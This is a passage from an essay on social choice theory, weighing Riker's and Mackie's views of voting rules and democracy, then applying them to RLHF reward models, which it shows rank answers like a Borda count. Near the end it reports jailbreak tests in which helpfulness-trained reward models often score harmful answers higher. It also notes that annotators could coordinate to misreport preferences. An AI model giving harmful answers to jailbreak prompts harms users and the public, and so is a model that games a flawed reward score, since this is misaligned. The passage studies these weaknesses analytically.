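*The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* tested more directly whether voting rules agree. It compared pairwise majority voting, the Borda count and plurality rule in four American Psychological Association elections, and found more agreement than the theoretical literature had led people to expect. But four elections in one professional association are a small sample, and plurality rule can choose a different winner from the other rules. In the estimates for 1860, it chose Lincoln while five other rules chose Douglas.

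The Borda count can also depart only so far from pairwise majority voting. It ranks candidates by their votes for minus their votes against, added up over all their one-to-one contests. The average total is always zero, because one candidate's net gain is another's loss. A Condorcet winner wins every contest, so it has a positive total and always has an above-average Borda score. A candidate who loses every contest always has a below-average one. Plurality rule has no such safeguard, and in the 21-voter example it elects A, who loses all three one-to-one contests.

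This is a good reason to think plurality is a worse guide to what voters want, which already weakens the second half of Riker's premise. The choice between the Borda count and pairwise majority voting is harder, because both use complete rankings. Much of the argument concerns independence of irrelevant alternatives, the one condition in Arrow's theorem that the Borda count violates.

### Two conditions that people call independence

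Independence sounds like common sense partly because people confuse it with contraction consistency, a condition on individual choice. Contraction consistency requires that an option chosen from a longer menu also be chosen from any shorter menu that contains it. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate the condition with a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, in which a diner violates it by choosing apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry after learning that there is also cherry.

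Levmore explains independence with an example of the same kind in his review of Mackie's book. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla might ask for strawberry if it becomes available, but should not switch to vanilla. Arrow's condition is different:

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's independence | Voters' opinions of other options | The collective ranking of X and Y, if nobody changes how they rank those two |
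| Contraction consistency | The options on the menu | The choice of X, if X is still available |

Mackie argues that even contraction consistency is not always rational. In his example, taken from Arrow, a person ranks cold war above hot war and hot war above disarmament, because disarming would mean surrender. If hot war becomes impossible, she prefers disarmament to cold war. Dowding replies that she hasn't been inconsistent, because disarmament is a different option once it no longer means surrender.

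Dowding's reply is convincing in this case, but the same argument can explain away almost any inconsistency. It also concerns how we interpret a person, whereas a group need not have a single set of reasons for its choices. Dowding himself says rational choice theory predicts that groups will sometimes violate conditions that individuals satisfy.

Arrow added to the confusion with an example about the Borda count. Suppose two voters rank four candidates X, Y, Z, W, and a third ranks them Z, W, X, Y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places, X beats Z by 10 to 8. If Y drops out and officials rescore the ballots with 3, 2 and 1 points, X and Z tie on 7. But if they keep the original scores and cross out Y, X still wins. Whether Y's withdrawal changes the result therefore depends on whether officials rescore the ballots. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that Arrow may have had a broader condition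 in mind, under which the collective ranking of X and Z depends only on how voters rank those two, whichever other candidates are on the ballot.

Majority cycles make consistency impossible for many other rules too. Whichever option wins in a three-way cycle, a majority prefers one of the others, which would win if only those two were on the ballot. So no rule can both follow the majority when there are two options and be consistent in every case. The failure in Burlington is less excusable because there was no cycle. Montroll would have beaten Kiss if the Republican, Kurt Wright, had not been on the ballot, and a majority also preferred Montroll to Wright.

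### Choosing a drink for a reception

Mackie's main example against independence is a reception at which the caterer will serve only one drink. In Dowding's slightly modified version, five guests from the Business School rank the drinks beer, coffee, water, tea, milk, pop. Four guests from the Law School rank them the same way, except that they put coffee ahead of beer. With 5 points for a first place and 0 for a last, beer beats coffee by 41 to 40. A majority of the guests also prefer beer to every other drink, so it is the Condorcet winner.

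Then four teetotal theologians replace the lawyers and rank the drinks coffee, water, tea, milk, pop, beer. Five guests still prefer beer to coffee and four still prefer coffee to beer, so a rule that satisfies independence must rank the two drinks as before. (Arrow's condition assumes the same voters throughout, so strictly we should imagine the four lawyers becoming teetotal.) But coffee now wins the Borda count by 40 to 25. Mackie thinks this is the better result, because an organiser who looks only at beer and coffee misses how badly beer suits the theologians.

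Dowding answers by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The Business School guests rank these four just below beer and above coffee, while the theologians put them at the very bottom, below beer. With ten drinks, the scores run from 9 to 0, and beer wins again. The theologians can then reverse the order in which they rank the five alcoholic drinks, so that beer comes last, and coffee wins:

| Ballots | Beer | Coffee | Borda winner |
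|---|---|---|---|
| Business and Law, six drinks | 41 | 40 | Beer |
| Business and Theology, six drinks | 25 | 40 | Coffee |
| Business and Theology, ten drinks | 61 | 56 | Beer |
| Ten drinks, theologians vote strategically | 45 | 56 | Coffee |
| Ten drinks, both groups vote strategically | 45 | 36 | Beer |

The last row goes one step beyond Dowding's example. If the Business School guests reverse the order of the five non-alcoholic drinks, coffee comes last on their ballots and beer beats wine by one point. The theologians could respond by agreeing to put pop first, and pop would then win with 56 points. Pop is their least favourite non-alcoholic option, but they can drink it, unlike beer.

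The first change in the table violates Arrow's independence condition, since only the voters' opinions of other drinks have changed. The second violates contraction consistency, because beer wins when there are ten drinks but not when there are only the original six. Dowding calls this another violation of Arrow's condition, but strictly it violates only the broader version that also covers changes to the menu.

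Dowding's example weakens the case for the Borda count more than Mackie's weakens the case for independence. Under the Borda count, an organiser who wants alcohol served can get it by persuading the caterer to offer a longer list, without changing anyone's opinion. Pairwise majority voting can't be manipulated this way, but it leaves the theologians with nothing to drink whichever list is offered, so it hardly solves the problem Mackie raised.

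### Does the Borda count measure intensity?

The theologians' case is appealing because they seem to mind beer much more than the Business School minds coffee. According to Dowding, Mackie calls the Borda count "more cardinal" than plurality or pairwise voting. A cardinal measure records how much more someone likes one option than another, while an ordinal one records only the order. Dowding thinks that there are no degrees of being cardinal and that the Borda count is not a cardinal measure.

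In the drinks example, a Business School guest gives beer one more point than coffee when there are six options, and five more when there are ten. The guest doesn't like beer any more than before, but the preference for it now has five times the weight. A theologian's preference for coffee is worth five points in both cases. The difference in scores between two options therefore depends on how many others a voter ranks between them, which depends on who wrote the list.

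Mackie's claim may still be partly right. If nobody chose the options with this dispute in mind, a voter who ranks eight options between two others probably cares more about the difference between those two than a voter who ranks them next to each other, so the number of options in between is weak evidence of intensity. The mathematician Donald Saari has proposed a weaker independence condition that allows the collective ranking of two options to depend on this number, and the Borda count satisfies it. But this evidence is least reliable when someone has a reason to add options, which is also when it would matter most.

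Dowding also doubts that intensity explains our sympathy for the theologians. Even if the Business School guests were alcoholics whose craving for a drink was stronger than the theologians' annoyance at having nothing, most of us would still side with the theologians. He thinks the liberal solution is to protect wishes like theirs with special rights, outside the ordinary vote. If he is right, the reception is poor evidence about how to count votes, because our judgement of the result depends on something rankings don't record.

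### Does neutrality justify independence?

McLean defends Arrow's independence condition by appealing to neutrality between options. In its plain sense, neutrality means that a rule must not favour an option because of what it is. If every voter swaps beer and coffee on their ballot, the result should swap them too. The Borda count is neutral in this sense but violates independence, so this kind of neutrality does not imply independence.

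A stronger kind of neutrality appears in Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem. Sen uses a lemma about groups of voters who can always impose their ranking of one pair of options, X above Y. The lemma shows that such a group can impose its ranking of any other pair, such as A above B. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a profile in which everyone ranks A above X and Y above B, and the group ranks X above Y. The group therefore ranks A above B, but the other voters may rank those two either way.
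2. The weak Pareto condition puts A above X and Y above B in the collective ranking, and the group's power puts X above Y. So A must come above B.
3. By independence, the positions of X and Y cannot affect the ranking of A against B. The group therefore gets its way on A and B in every profile, not just this one.

The third step would fail without independence. Since the lemma derives a kind of neutrality from Arrow's conditions, including independence, it cannot be used to justify independence. This stronger neutrality requires that if voters rank A against B in one profile just as they rank X against Y in another, the collective ranking of A against B must match that of X against Y. When both pairs are the same, this requirement is Arrow's independence. If McLean means neutrality in this sense, his defence assumes what it is supposed to prove.

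Plain neutrality can even be a reason to reject independence. Holliday and Pacuit compare two profiles, each with three groups of equal size:

| Group | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

In the first profile, two thirds of voters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer A to C, so A should surely defeat B. In the second, every voter ranks A against B as before, but the majorities form a perfect cycle. If A defeats B here, a rule that treats all voters and options alike must also let B defeat C and C defeat A, which leaves no winner. The only fair result is a tie. So a fair rule must let A defeat B in the first profile but not in the second, which violates independence.

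This is a better argument against Arrow's independence condition than Mackie's example of the theologians' reception, because it doesn't depend on anyone's religious objections or on guesses about intensity. It also doesn't favour the Borda count. Holliday and Pacuit believe that a Condorcet winner should always win, so they would choose beer for the reception. Like Mackie, they reject Arrow's condition, but they disagree with him about this example.

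### Arrow's theorem without any cycles

Many of Riker's critics reply that cycles are too rare to matter. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that this reply fails even if cycles never occur. He separates Arrow's theorem, an abstract statement about rankings, from its applications. Someone applying the theorem to a voting rule can reasonably ask which preferences voters will have in practice, but a definition of the popular will is a principle, which can fail even in an imaginary case.

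He tests the principle that an election result lacks legitimacy if the people prefer another possible result. Populists intend this principle to cover hypothetical elections as well as actual ones. They would say, for instance, that a winner would have been illegitimate if the people had preferred the loser. On the most natural reading, the people prefer one outcome to another when a majority does.

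Ingham then describes an election with three decent candidates and honest campaigns. Voters are well informed, deliberate carefully and vote sincerely, and there is no worrying political inequality. The Borda count elects B, but one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third majority prefers C to A. According to the principle, B's victory is illegitimate, and so would be a victory for A or C. Yet it is hard to see how an election could have no legitimate outcome when everyone has behaved well and nothing is wrong with the institutions.

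Treating votes as judgements about the common good does not avoid the problem, because majorities can form the same cycle in their judgements. Ingham's case also can't be dismissed as unlikely. Philosophers regularly use improbable cases to test moral principles, such as the choice between letting a runaway trolley kill five people and diverting it to kill one. Ingham's case is much less strange than the trolley case, since cycles have occurred in real elections.

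The argument seems to succeed against the principle as he states it. A populist could instead claim only that a Condorcet winner ought to win whenever there is one. But then something else, such as the fairness of the procedure, must make the outcome legitimate when there is a cycle, and one could ask why that isn't enough in every election. Ingham thinks our intuitions about legitimacy depend on the institutions and people's conduct, not on whether the result expresses a popular will.

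Ingham's conclusion differs slightly from Riker's, because he holds that B takes office legitimately in the imaginary election. He also says that his argument does not cover manipulation or how often voting rules disagree, so it gives no reason to think that actual results are meaningless.

### Resolving a cycle by its margins

A populist could also keep the principle and change what it means for the people to prefer one option to another. Holliday and Pacuit's Split Cycle rule makes this possible. It uses the margin of each majority, which is the number of voters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. In every cycle, the rule sets aside the majority with the smallest margin. All remaining majorities count as defeats, and the undefeated candidate wins.

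The cycle in the 2022 Oakland school board election, mentioned earlier, had very unequal margins and shows how this works:

| Majority | Margin | Under Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Resnick over Manigo | 557 | Counts as a defeat |
| Hutchinson over Resnick | 299 | Counts as a defeat |
| Manigo over Hutchinson | 46 | Set aside |

Resnick and Manigo are each defeated, so Hutchinson wins. The three majorities form a cycle, so they cannot all count as defeats, and the rule discards the one with the smallest margin, 46. The rule always leaves at least one candidate undefeated. If every candidate were defeated, some of the defeats would form a cycle, but the rule has already removed the majority with the smallest margin from every cycle.

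Holliday and Pacuit do not rest their case on this intuition alone. They list six conditions that any rule for deciding defeats should meet:

- It treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.
- It always leaves someone undefeated.
- Duplicating every voter does not cancel a defeat.
- In a two-candidate election, moving up on a ballot never costs a candidate a win.
- Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes nothing.
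- If A defeats B, then A still defeats B in any profile where voters rank those two the same way and the other margins have only shrunk or disappeared.

The last condition is a weaker form of independence. A new or stronger cycle can cancel a defeat, but the defeat can never reverse as long as each voter's ranking of the two candidates stays the same. Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle meets all six conditions, and that every defeat under any other rule that meets them is also a defeat under Split Cycle.

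This does not contradict Arrow, because Split Cycle relaxes two of his requirements. It replaces full independence with the weaker form, and its defeats must not form a cycle but need not produce a complete ranking of the candidates. Related theorems show that, under some further conditions, relaxing only one of these requirements gives some voter a veto.

Holliday and Pacuit conclude that many cycles can be resolved rationally, but they do not claim that all can. If the three margins in a cycle are equal, no candidate has a stronger claim to win, so the result is a tie. But two-candidate elections can also end in a tie, and nobody thinks this makes democracy incoherent.

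If "the people prefer X to Y" means that X defeats Y under Split Cycle, then every election has at least one outcome that the people consider no worse than any other. This removes the most awkward feature of Ingham's example, but others remain. Split Cycle might leave A as the only undefeated candidate in an election that B won under the Borda count. The revised principle would then make B's victory illegitimate, even though the voters had agreed to use the Borda count and everyone had followed the rules. A populist who finds that hard to accept has probably conceded Ingham's main point about legitimacy.

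### When several rules are defensible

In Oakland, the Borda count and Split Cycle choose different winners. Resnick comes first in the Borda count if the candidates missing from a ballot share the points for the remaining places equally. Resnick's net total over the two contests is 557 − 299 = 258 votes, compared with 299 − 46 = 253 for Hutchinson and −511 for Manigo. Because the lead is only five votes, another way of handling incomplete ballots could put Hutchinson first.

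A defender of the Borda count can object that Split Cycle ignores how heavily Resnick beat Manigo. Holliday and Pacuit can reply that a majority preferred Hutchinson to Resnick, and that the Borda count sometimes overrides very large majorities. If one voter ranks five candidates X, A, B, C, Y and three voters rank them Y, X, A, B, C, then X wins the Borda count by 13 points to 12, although three quarters of the voters prefer Y to X. The two sides disagree about what should count as evidence of a group's preference, so more ballots from the same voters would not settle the dispute.

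The Oakland result is arbitrary in a limited sense. The ballots do not determine whether Hutchinson or Resnick should win until someone chooses a rule, but they count heavily against Manigo, who loses under both rules. The Minneapolis election also had a cycle, but Arab comes first among the three candidates in it under both rules, so even a real cycle does not always make the winner depend on which of the two rules is used.

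It also matters who chooses the rule and when. If a city adopts a rule before anyone knows how people will vote, the choice between two defensible winners may be a matter of convention, but nobody has made it to help one of them. When the organiser lengthens the drinks list after learning what the guests like, the result depends on his preference for alcohol as well as on their rankings, so the guests have good reason to call it arbitrary in a stronger sense.

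Riker was right that no theorem picks out a single correct rule. But his conclusion follows only if the reasons for choosing among rules are so weak that any winner is as good as another, and they are not that weak. Of the three candidates the 21 voters could elect, B and C each have a serious claim to be the group's choice, while A's only claim is a lead in first choices.

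## Voting as a power to remove officials

An election can remove a bad official even if it picks the wrong one of two defensible winners, and Riker based his own view of democracy on this possibility. A liberal in his sense asks only whether voters could reject the person in office, not whether the winner was what the people wanted. Officials who know they can lose their jobs should be more careful with their power.

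In *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* (2021), a sympathetic review of Riker's book for the Cato Institute, Pierre Lemieux suggests that Theodore Roosevelt may have been the Condorcet winner in the 1912 US presidential election, although Woodrow Wilson won. A populist would have to call that a failure, but by Riker's standard the election worked, because voters were able to remove the sitting president, William Howard Taft, who came third with less than a quarter of the vote.

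### The origins of the liberal view

Riker traced the idea to James Madison, who in 1788 defined a republic as a government that gets its powers from the great body of the people and is run by officials who serve for a limited period or during good behaviour. That definition does not require policy to match public opinion. Schumpeter gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1942, describing democracy as a competition among leaders for people's votes. Riker put more weight than Schumpeter did on removing leaders rather than choosing them, but both left policy to the officials.

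According to Dowding, Riker had two dangers in mind, oppression and inefficiency, and thought that the threat of losing office would discourage both. He did not claim much for it. He called the voters' power an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto", with at least the potential of "preventing tyranny and rendering officials responsive". The political scientist John Mueller endorsed this view in a 1999 book, in a passage that the blogger DBx (2021) reprints in *Quotation of the Day…*

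Riker wanted more than elections to limit what winners could do, because a winner may owe the victory to the voting rule. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2013), he wrote that the main defence against populism was to keep the constitutional limits inherited from "eighteenth-century Whiggery". According to the Cato Institute review, he relied most on elections, two-chamber legislatures and decentralisation, and noticeably less on independent courts. Lemieux thinks he underestimated the courts.

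Ingham mentions two proposals that worried Riker. One was a national system of citizens' grand juries to instruct members of Congress. The other was a scheme in which citizens would listen to debates and then vote on laws by pushing a button. Riker expected such ideas to become more popular as technology improved.

### If results are arbitrary, so are removals

Coleman and Ferejohn objected in 1986 that voters remove officials through election results, so if the results are arbitrary, the removals are too. An official who may lose office however they act then has no reason to behave well.

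Mackie (2003), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, argues that Riker's liberalism amounts to the random removal of officials. He compares elections with machines that test coins, which should accept real coins and reject worthless slugs. A machine that rejects half of everything put into it does reject some slugs, but it is no use for keeping them out, because it rejects real coins just as often.

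In the first chapter of *Democracy Defended*, "A long, dark shadow over democratic politics", Mackie defines a "liberalist" theory as one that requires only the random removal of elected officials. This is a little unfair to Riker, whose phrase was "sometimes random". The threat of removal can still deter officials even if removal is sometimes random. But "sometimes" also creates a difficulty for Riker. If some removals are not random, some election results reflect something of what voters thought, and he had said that results were meaningless.

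Mackie calls Riker's position plebiscitarianism, a term Dowding explains as dictatorship with regular plebiscites. Dowding defends a broader form of liberal democracy, but concedes that if it resembles democracy in Britain, "plebiscitarianism might be a good description".

### An official deciding whether to take a bribe

Dowding replies that an arbitrary result need not be random. Riker admitted that good officials will sometimes lose and bad ones will sometimes survive. His argument that elections give officials a reason to behave well requires only a correlation between bad conduct and removal.

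Suppose an official can take a bribe worth 20, and another term in office is worth 100. Let *g* be the chance that voters remove an official who refuses the bribe and *b* the chance that they remove one who accepts it. Refusing is worth 100(1 − *g*) and accepting is worth 20 + 100(1 − *b*). The official does better by refusing if 100(*b* − *g*) is more than 20, which means that taking the bribe must raise the chance of removal by more than 20 percentage points.

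| Honest officials removed | Corrupt officials removed | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100 | 20 | Refuse |
| 40% | 65% | 60 | 55 | Refuse |
| 40% | 55% | 60 | 65 | Accept |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 70 | Accept |

The second row best illustrates Dowding's point. These voters remove two fifths of honest officials and keep more than a third of corrupt ones, yet an official still does better to refuse the bribe. The incentive depends only on the gap between the removal rates for honest and corrupt officials, so rates of 10 and 35 per cent would have the same effect.

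A correlation is not always enough to deter corruption. In the third row, corrupt officials are also more likely to lose, but a gap of 15 points deters only bribes worth less than 15. Dowding recognises that the strength of the correlation may vary with the electoral system, including how voters get their information. No voting pattern can deter officials who cannot run again, because they have no second term to lose.

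### What the correlation requires of voters

So Riker's liberalism can survive the objection. But the only plausible source of the correlation is that voters form opinions of officials and the count records those opinions at least roughly.

Each voter's tendency to vote against corrupt officials can be very slight. Suppose each of 1,001 voters, deciding independently, has a 52 per cent chance of voting against a corrupt official and a 48 per cent chance of voting against an honest one. A majority will then remove about 90 per cent of corrupt officials and 10 per cent of honest ones. If votes were unrelated to what voters thought of the official, both figures would be about 50 per cent, and elections would give officials no incentive to be honest.

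Election results then carry information about which officials are corrupt. If half of all officials face larger temptations and take bribes anyway, then at the removal rates in the second row of the table, about 62 per cent of the officials whom voters remove will be corrupt, compared with 50 per cent if removals were random. Removal is therefore weak evidence that any one official was corrupt, but the deterrent Riker relies on cannot exist without that evidence.

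Mackie takes any such correlation to support populism. Dowding says he is not sure why, since populism and liberalism are two interpretations of the same elections, not two ways of voting. He considers the coin machines irrelevant for the same reason. The disagreement is partly about words. Mackie's populism requires only a systematic link between opinion and policy, and an official who refuses bribes for fear of the voters would provide one. But learning that most people disliked an official does not reveal which policies they would prefer. Dowding seems right that the correlation falls well short of a popular will, and Mackie seems right that it rules out meaningless results.

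Riker's best answer would be that keeping or removing one person is a question with two options, so cycles cannot occur and nobody gains by voting insincerely. This would be a good defence of recall votes, which decide only whether an official stays. In ordinary elections, though, voters remove an incumbent by electing somebody else. Under plurality rule, an incumbent with 40 per cent of the vote survives if two challengers split the rest 35 to 25, even if all the challengers' supporters wanted the incumbent out. An official who is good at dividing opponents may then be safer than one who behaves well. Riker called this skill heresthetic, and it helps officials escape the veto he relied on.

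### Agreeing on what counts as bad conduct

Voters must also share some idea of what a bad official is. Ferejohn explored this in a 1986 model of electoral control, which Dowding cites as a Rikerian argument about accountability. In the model, voters set a standard and re-elect an official who meets it. If each voter looks only at their own share of the benefits, the official can play voters off against one another.

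Suppose three equal groups each vote to re-elect an official who gives them 30. The official has 90 to spend and can keep whatever is left over. Two groups make a majority, so the official pays them 60 and keeps 30. The excluded group would rather have something than nothing, so it lowers its demand to 20. The official now pays that group 20 and one of the others 30, and keeps 40. The newly excluded group lowers its demand in turn, and the bidding continues until the official keeps nearly everything. Voters who judge the official by total spending avoid this problem, because the official cannot win a majority by paying only the groups that ask for the least.

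In the first case, every voter knows exactly what they want and votes accordingly, but the voters have almost no control over the official. They also need a shared standard, which can be much simpler than a collective ranking of policies but goes beyond Riker's requirement that removal be possible.

Mackie's second charge is that the justification for Riker's liberalism itself relies on a popular will or a public good. Dowding says voters can remove an official who does badly, "however that is thought of by the electorate". If voters disagree about what counts as doing badly, someone has to combine their opinions. If "badly" instead means oppressively or inefficiently, there is a public good after all, and voters must be able to recognise it.

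Riker made an exception for near-unanimous votes. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute review, he wrote that votes on the public interest will not reveal it "without substantial unanimity". Nearly everyone opposes bribery, and when nine voters in ten agree, the usual voting rules produce the same result. Elections can therefore punish abuses that almost everybody condemns, despite what Arrow proved about other cases. This is probably the most defensible form of the liberal view.

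The power to remove officials offers little protection to a minority whose oppression the majority supports. Southern politicians who kept Black citizens from voting had no reason to fear removal for it, because the people they harmed could not vote and most voters approved.

### Power to remove without control over policy

Ingham tests Riker's requirement with a hypothetical voting rule. After everyone has voted, someone rolls a hundred dice, and the incumbent loses only if a challenger has won a majority and every die shows a six. Removal is possible under this rule, but the chance of rolling all sixes is about 1 in 6.5 × 10^77. Riker's theory, as he stated it, provides no grounds for rejecting the rule.

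A stricter requirement is that any majority whose members act together can be certain of removing the incumbent. This excludes the dice but not Ingham's next case, which he calls class rule. In this case, anyone may run for office, but only members of a privileged class do. They agree about good policy, disagree in important respects with everyone outside the class, and want office only to carry out that policy. Voters can remove these officials at every election but will always get a like-minded successor.

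In the bribery model, such an official loses nothing by leaving office, because someone else will do the same work. Even voters who always judged officials' conduct correctly would have no influence over policy. Riker might reply that in a free society somebody from outside the class would soon run. That is likely, but it does not explain what is wrong with class rule in the meantime. The natural explanation is that the policies go against what most citizens want, but Riker had called the idea of a popular will empty.

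Ingham also gives the real case of Spain, which supported the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 although a large majority of its citizens opposed the war. Spanish voters removed the governing party a year later, three days after the Madrid train bombings, and the new government withdrew the troops. The veto worked in a sense, but it came after the invasion, and one cannot tell from the result how many voters were punishing the government for the war and how many for its response to the bombings.

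### Why Riker's argument may favour direct democracy

Ingham uses a taxi to distinguish two kinds of control. The driver controls where the car goes by driving it, even if the driver's wishes are so inconsistent that the car goes in circles. The passenger controls the destination only if the driver would go wherever the passenger wanted, and that condition makes no sense if the passenger has no consistent wishes.

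Citizens who vote on laws in an assembly are like the driver. Any majority of them can block any proposal, whatever their preferences and whether or not majorities cycle. Citizens who elect legislators are like the passenger. Explaining how they control policy means showing that legislators respond to what they want, which requires some account of what they want as a group. Ingham concludes that if Riker is right that no such account makes sense, Riker has undermined the representative government he favoured but not the direct democracy he opposed.

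This is a strong argument against Riker, who wanted elections to make officials "responsive" but could not say to what. It supports direct democracy less strongly, because a majority can use its power to block a proposal only if its members coordinate. An assembly that votes sincerely can follow a series of proposals to a policy that all its members dislike, as the three voters did in the spending example. Ingham claims only that direct control is coherent, not that it is desirable. He tentatively suggests that people might value an equal share in it, especially when elected officials come disproportionately from wealthier groups.

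Ingham also shows why responsiveness is hard to define when there is no Condorcet winner. Any rule for how a government should respond in such cases must do at least one of three things: treat citizens unequally, sometimes choose a policy when everyone thinks another is better, or sometimes drop a policy for a rival after the policy has gained support against that rival. He does not think the task is hopeless, since researchers already have plausible measures of how closely policy follows opinion, even without a definition that covers every case.

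### Between Rousseau and Schumpeter

Riker took Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher of the general will, as the model populist. McLean objects that refuting Rousseau does not prove Schumpeter right. Riker considered two justifications for democracy and kept one after rejecting the other, but there are more than two. The Cato Institute review describes Riker's liberalism as including any democratic system that does not treat the will of the people as sacrosanct. A liberal in this sense can still think elections do more than remove officials.

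In Joshua Cohen's epistemic view, people should adjust their judgements about the common good in light of what others conclude. This gives votes a use they lack in Riker's account. Someone who thinks an official is honest has a reason to reconsider after learning that two thirds of the voters disagreed. But the question of how much a town should spend on schools and how much on roads may have no correct answer, unlike the question of whether an official stole money. And if most people vote out of party loyalty, a voter learns very little from how the others voted.

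In *The Logic of Democracy* (2006), the political scientist Anthony McGann defends majority rule because it treats citizens as equals, not because it discovers what they want as a group. The mathematician Kenneth May had shown in 1952 that, between two options, only majority voting treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. Riker discussed this result in his book but did not draw a comparable defence of majority rule from it.

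With more than two options, political equality may leave several outcomes open. McGann sees this as a protection for minorities. Suppose three groups are dividing 100 units by majority vote. Two can agree to take 50 each, but the third can then offer one of them 60 and keep 40. Since any majority can break up in this way, no group has to lose for ever. The economist James Buchanan had similarly argued in 1954 that temporary domination by changing majorities is better than a stable majority continuously exploiting a minority.

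If McGann is right, cycles are a reason to trust majority rule, and some of the institutions Riker favoured look worse. A second chamber protects the status quo, whoever benefits from it. In 1847 the Senate protected slaveholders by refusing to accept the Wilmot Proviso, and enslaved people could not vote for either chamber. But the protection McGann describes is most reliable when people are dividing money, because cycles are then easy to produce. It does much less for a minority that most voters dislike, because nobody wants to form a coalition with it. Cycles are also rare in ranked ballots, which supports Mackie's argument but is less favourable to McGann's, since the protection McGann describes depends on them.

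Ingham responds in his later book *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019) by giving up the idea of a single people that controls policy. He argues that there are many overlapping majorities, and that each can have some control if it would get its way on a matter its members cared about strongly enough. In the earlier example of a public with cyclic preferences about a war, a government cannot satisfy all three majorities at once, but it may be unable to ignore any of them. On this account, the problem in Spain in 2003 was that a large majority strongly opposed the war and could not stop the government from supporting it. This criticism does not require Spaniards to have had a collective will about anything else.

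## What aggregated public input to AI can be taken to mean

Companies that build AI systems also combine many people's preferences into a single result. They ask people to compare a chatbot's answers and train it on the comparisons, and some have asked the public how a chatbot should behave. Riker and Mackie wrote about elections and legislatures, so applying either position to this input is an inference. But someone still has to write the options and choose a rule for combining the responses, and Riker's argument begins with those choices.

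### How comparisons become scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a numerical score. They then adjust the chatbot so that it tends to produce high-scoring answers.

The usual method fits the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the gap between two answers' scores to predict what share of people will prefer each. If answers *a* and *b* have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the predicted share who prefer *a* is e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)). If the scores are equal, the predicted split is even. If one answer leads by one point, the predicted share who prefer it is 73 per cent. Training looks for the scores that best fit the recorded choices.

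The formula allows for people who choose inconsistently, but it gives each answer a single score for everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators disagree with each other, training ranks the answers in the same way as the Borda count. One answer scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher average share of wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

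When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average predicted share of wins equals its average share in the data, leaving aside a small penalty on extreme scores that does not affect the order. If the two shares differed, raising or lowering that answer's score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score also has a higher average predicted share, so the scores put the answers in the Borda order.

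### A winner that most annotators did not choose

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a relative. Answer A recommends a course of action, answer B sets out the arguments on both sides, and answer C suggests talking to a financial adviser. The annotators fall into three groups:

| Share of annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C |
| 25% | A, C, B |
| 45% | B, C, A |

A is the first choice of 55 per cent, so it beats both of the other answers and is the Condorcet winner. But its average share of wins is only 55 per cent. B gets 45 per cent against A and 75 per cent against C, an average of 60 per cent, so B receives the highest score. The fitted scores make these predictions:

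| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 47% |
| A over C | 55% | 63% |
| B over C | 75% | 67% |

The first prediction is on the wrong side of 50 per cent, so a chatbot trained to maximise the score would set out the arguments on both sides, even though most annotators wanted a recommendation.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found the same thing in a simulation with five imaginary people. Two ranked three colours red, green, blue, and the other three ranked them blue, red, green. RLHF chose red almost every time, even though three of the five put blue first. A method based on maximal lotteries almost always chose blue. A maximal lottery elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws the winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the majorities.

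A defender of the Borda count might be happy with B, since 45 per cent of annotators put A last and only 25 per cent put B last. Oddly, though, the Borda count can be used without anyone having chosen it for this purpose, because it follows from a formula for modelling inconsistent choices. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argues that social choice theory helps by making the value judgements in such procedures explicit.

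Changing the voting rule would still not capture how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less. Most users gain a little, but the students who need the grants lose a great deal. With only two options, the Borda count and pairwise majority voting both give this result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone.

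### Who chooses the comparisons

The Borda result assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if they don't, the scores also depend on which comparisons the data contain. In the example about lending money, if nobody compares B with C, the only evidence about either answer is that it lost to A by 55 to 45. A then gets the highest score, though it didn't when every pair was compared equally often.

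This is a kind of agenda control, like the sequence of questions that steered the flying club, but it need not be deliberate. A developer could get either result just by trying to save money on annotation. An outsider would also find it hard to notice without seeing how often annotators compared each pair.

Annotators could also try to influence the scores, because the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, gives them an incentive to misreport their preferences. If more than a third of the group that ranks the answers in the order A, B, C claimed to prefer C to B, A would overtake B. An annotator who sees only a few pairs and doesn't know how others chose probably could not plan this, but an organised group might.

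The comparisons may not even concern the same question. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Comparisons used in training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher |
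|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| Both | 25.1% |

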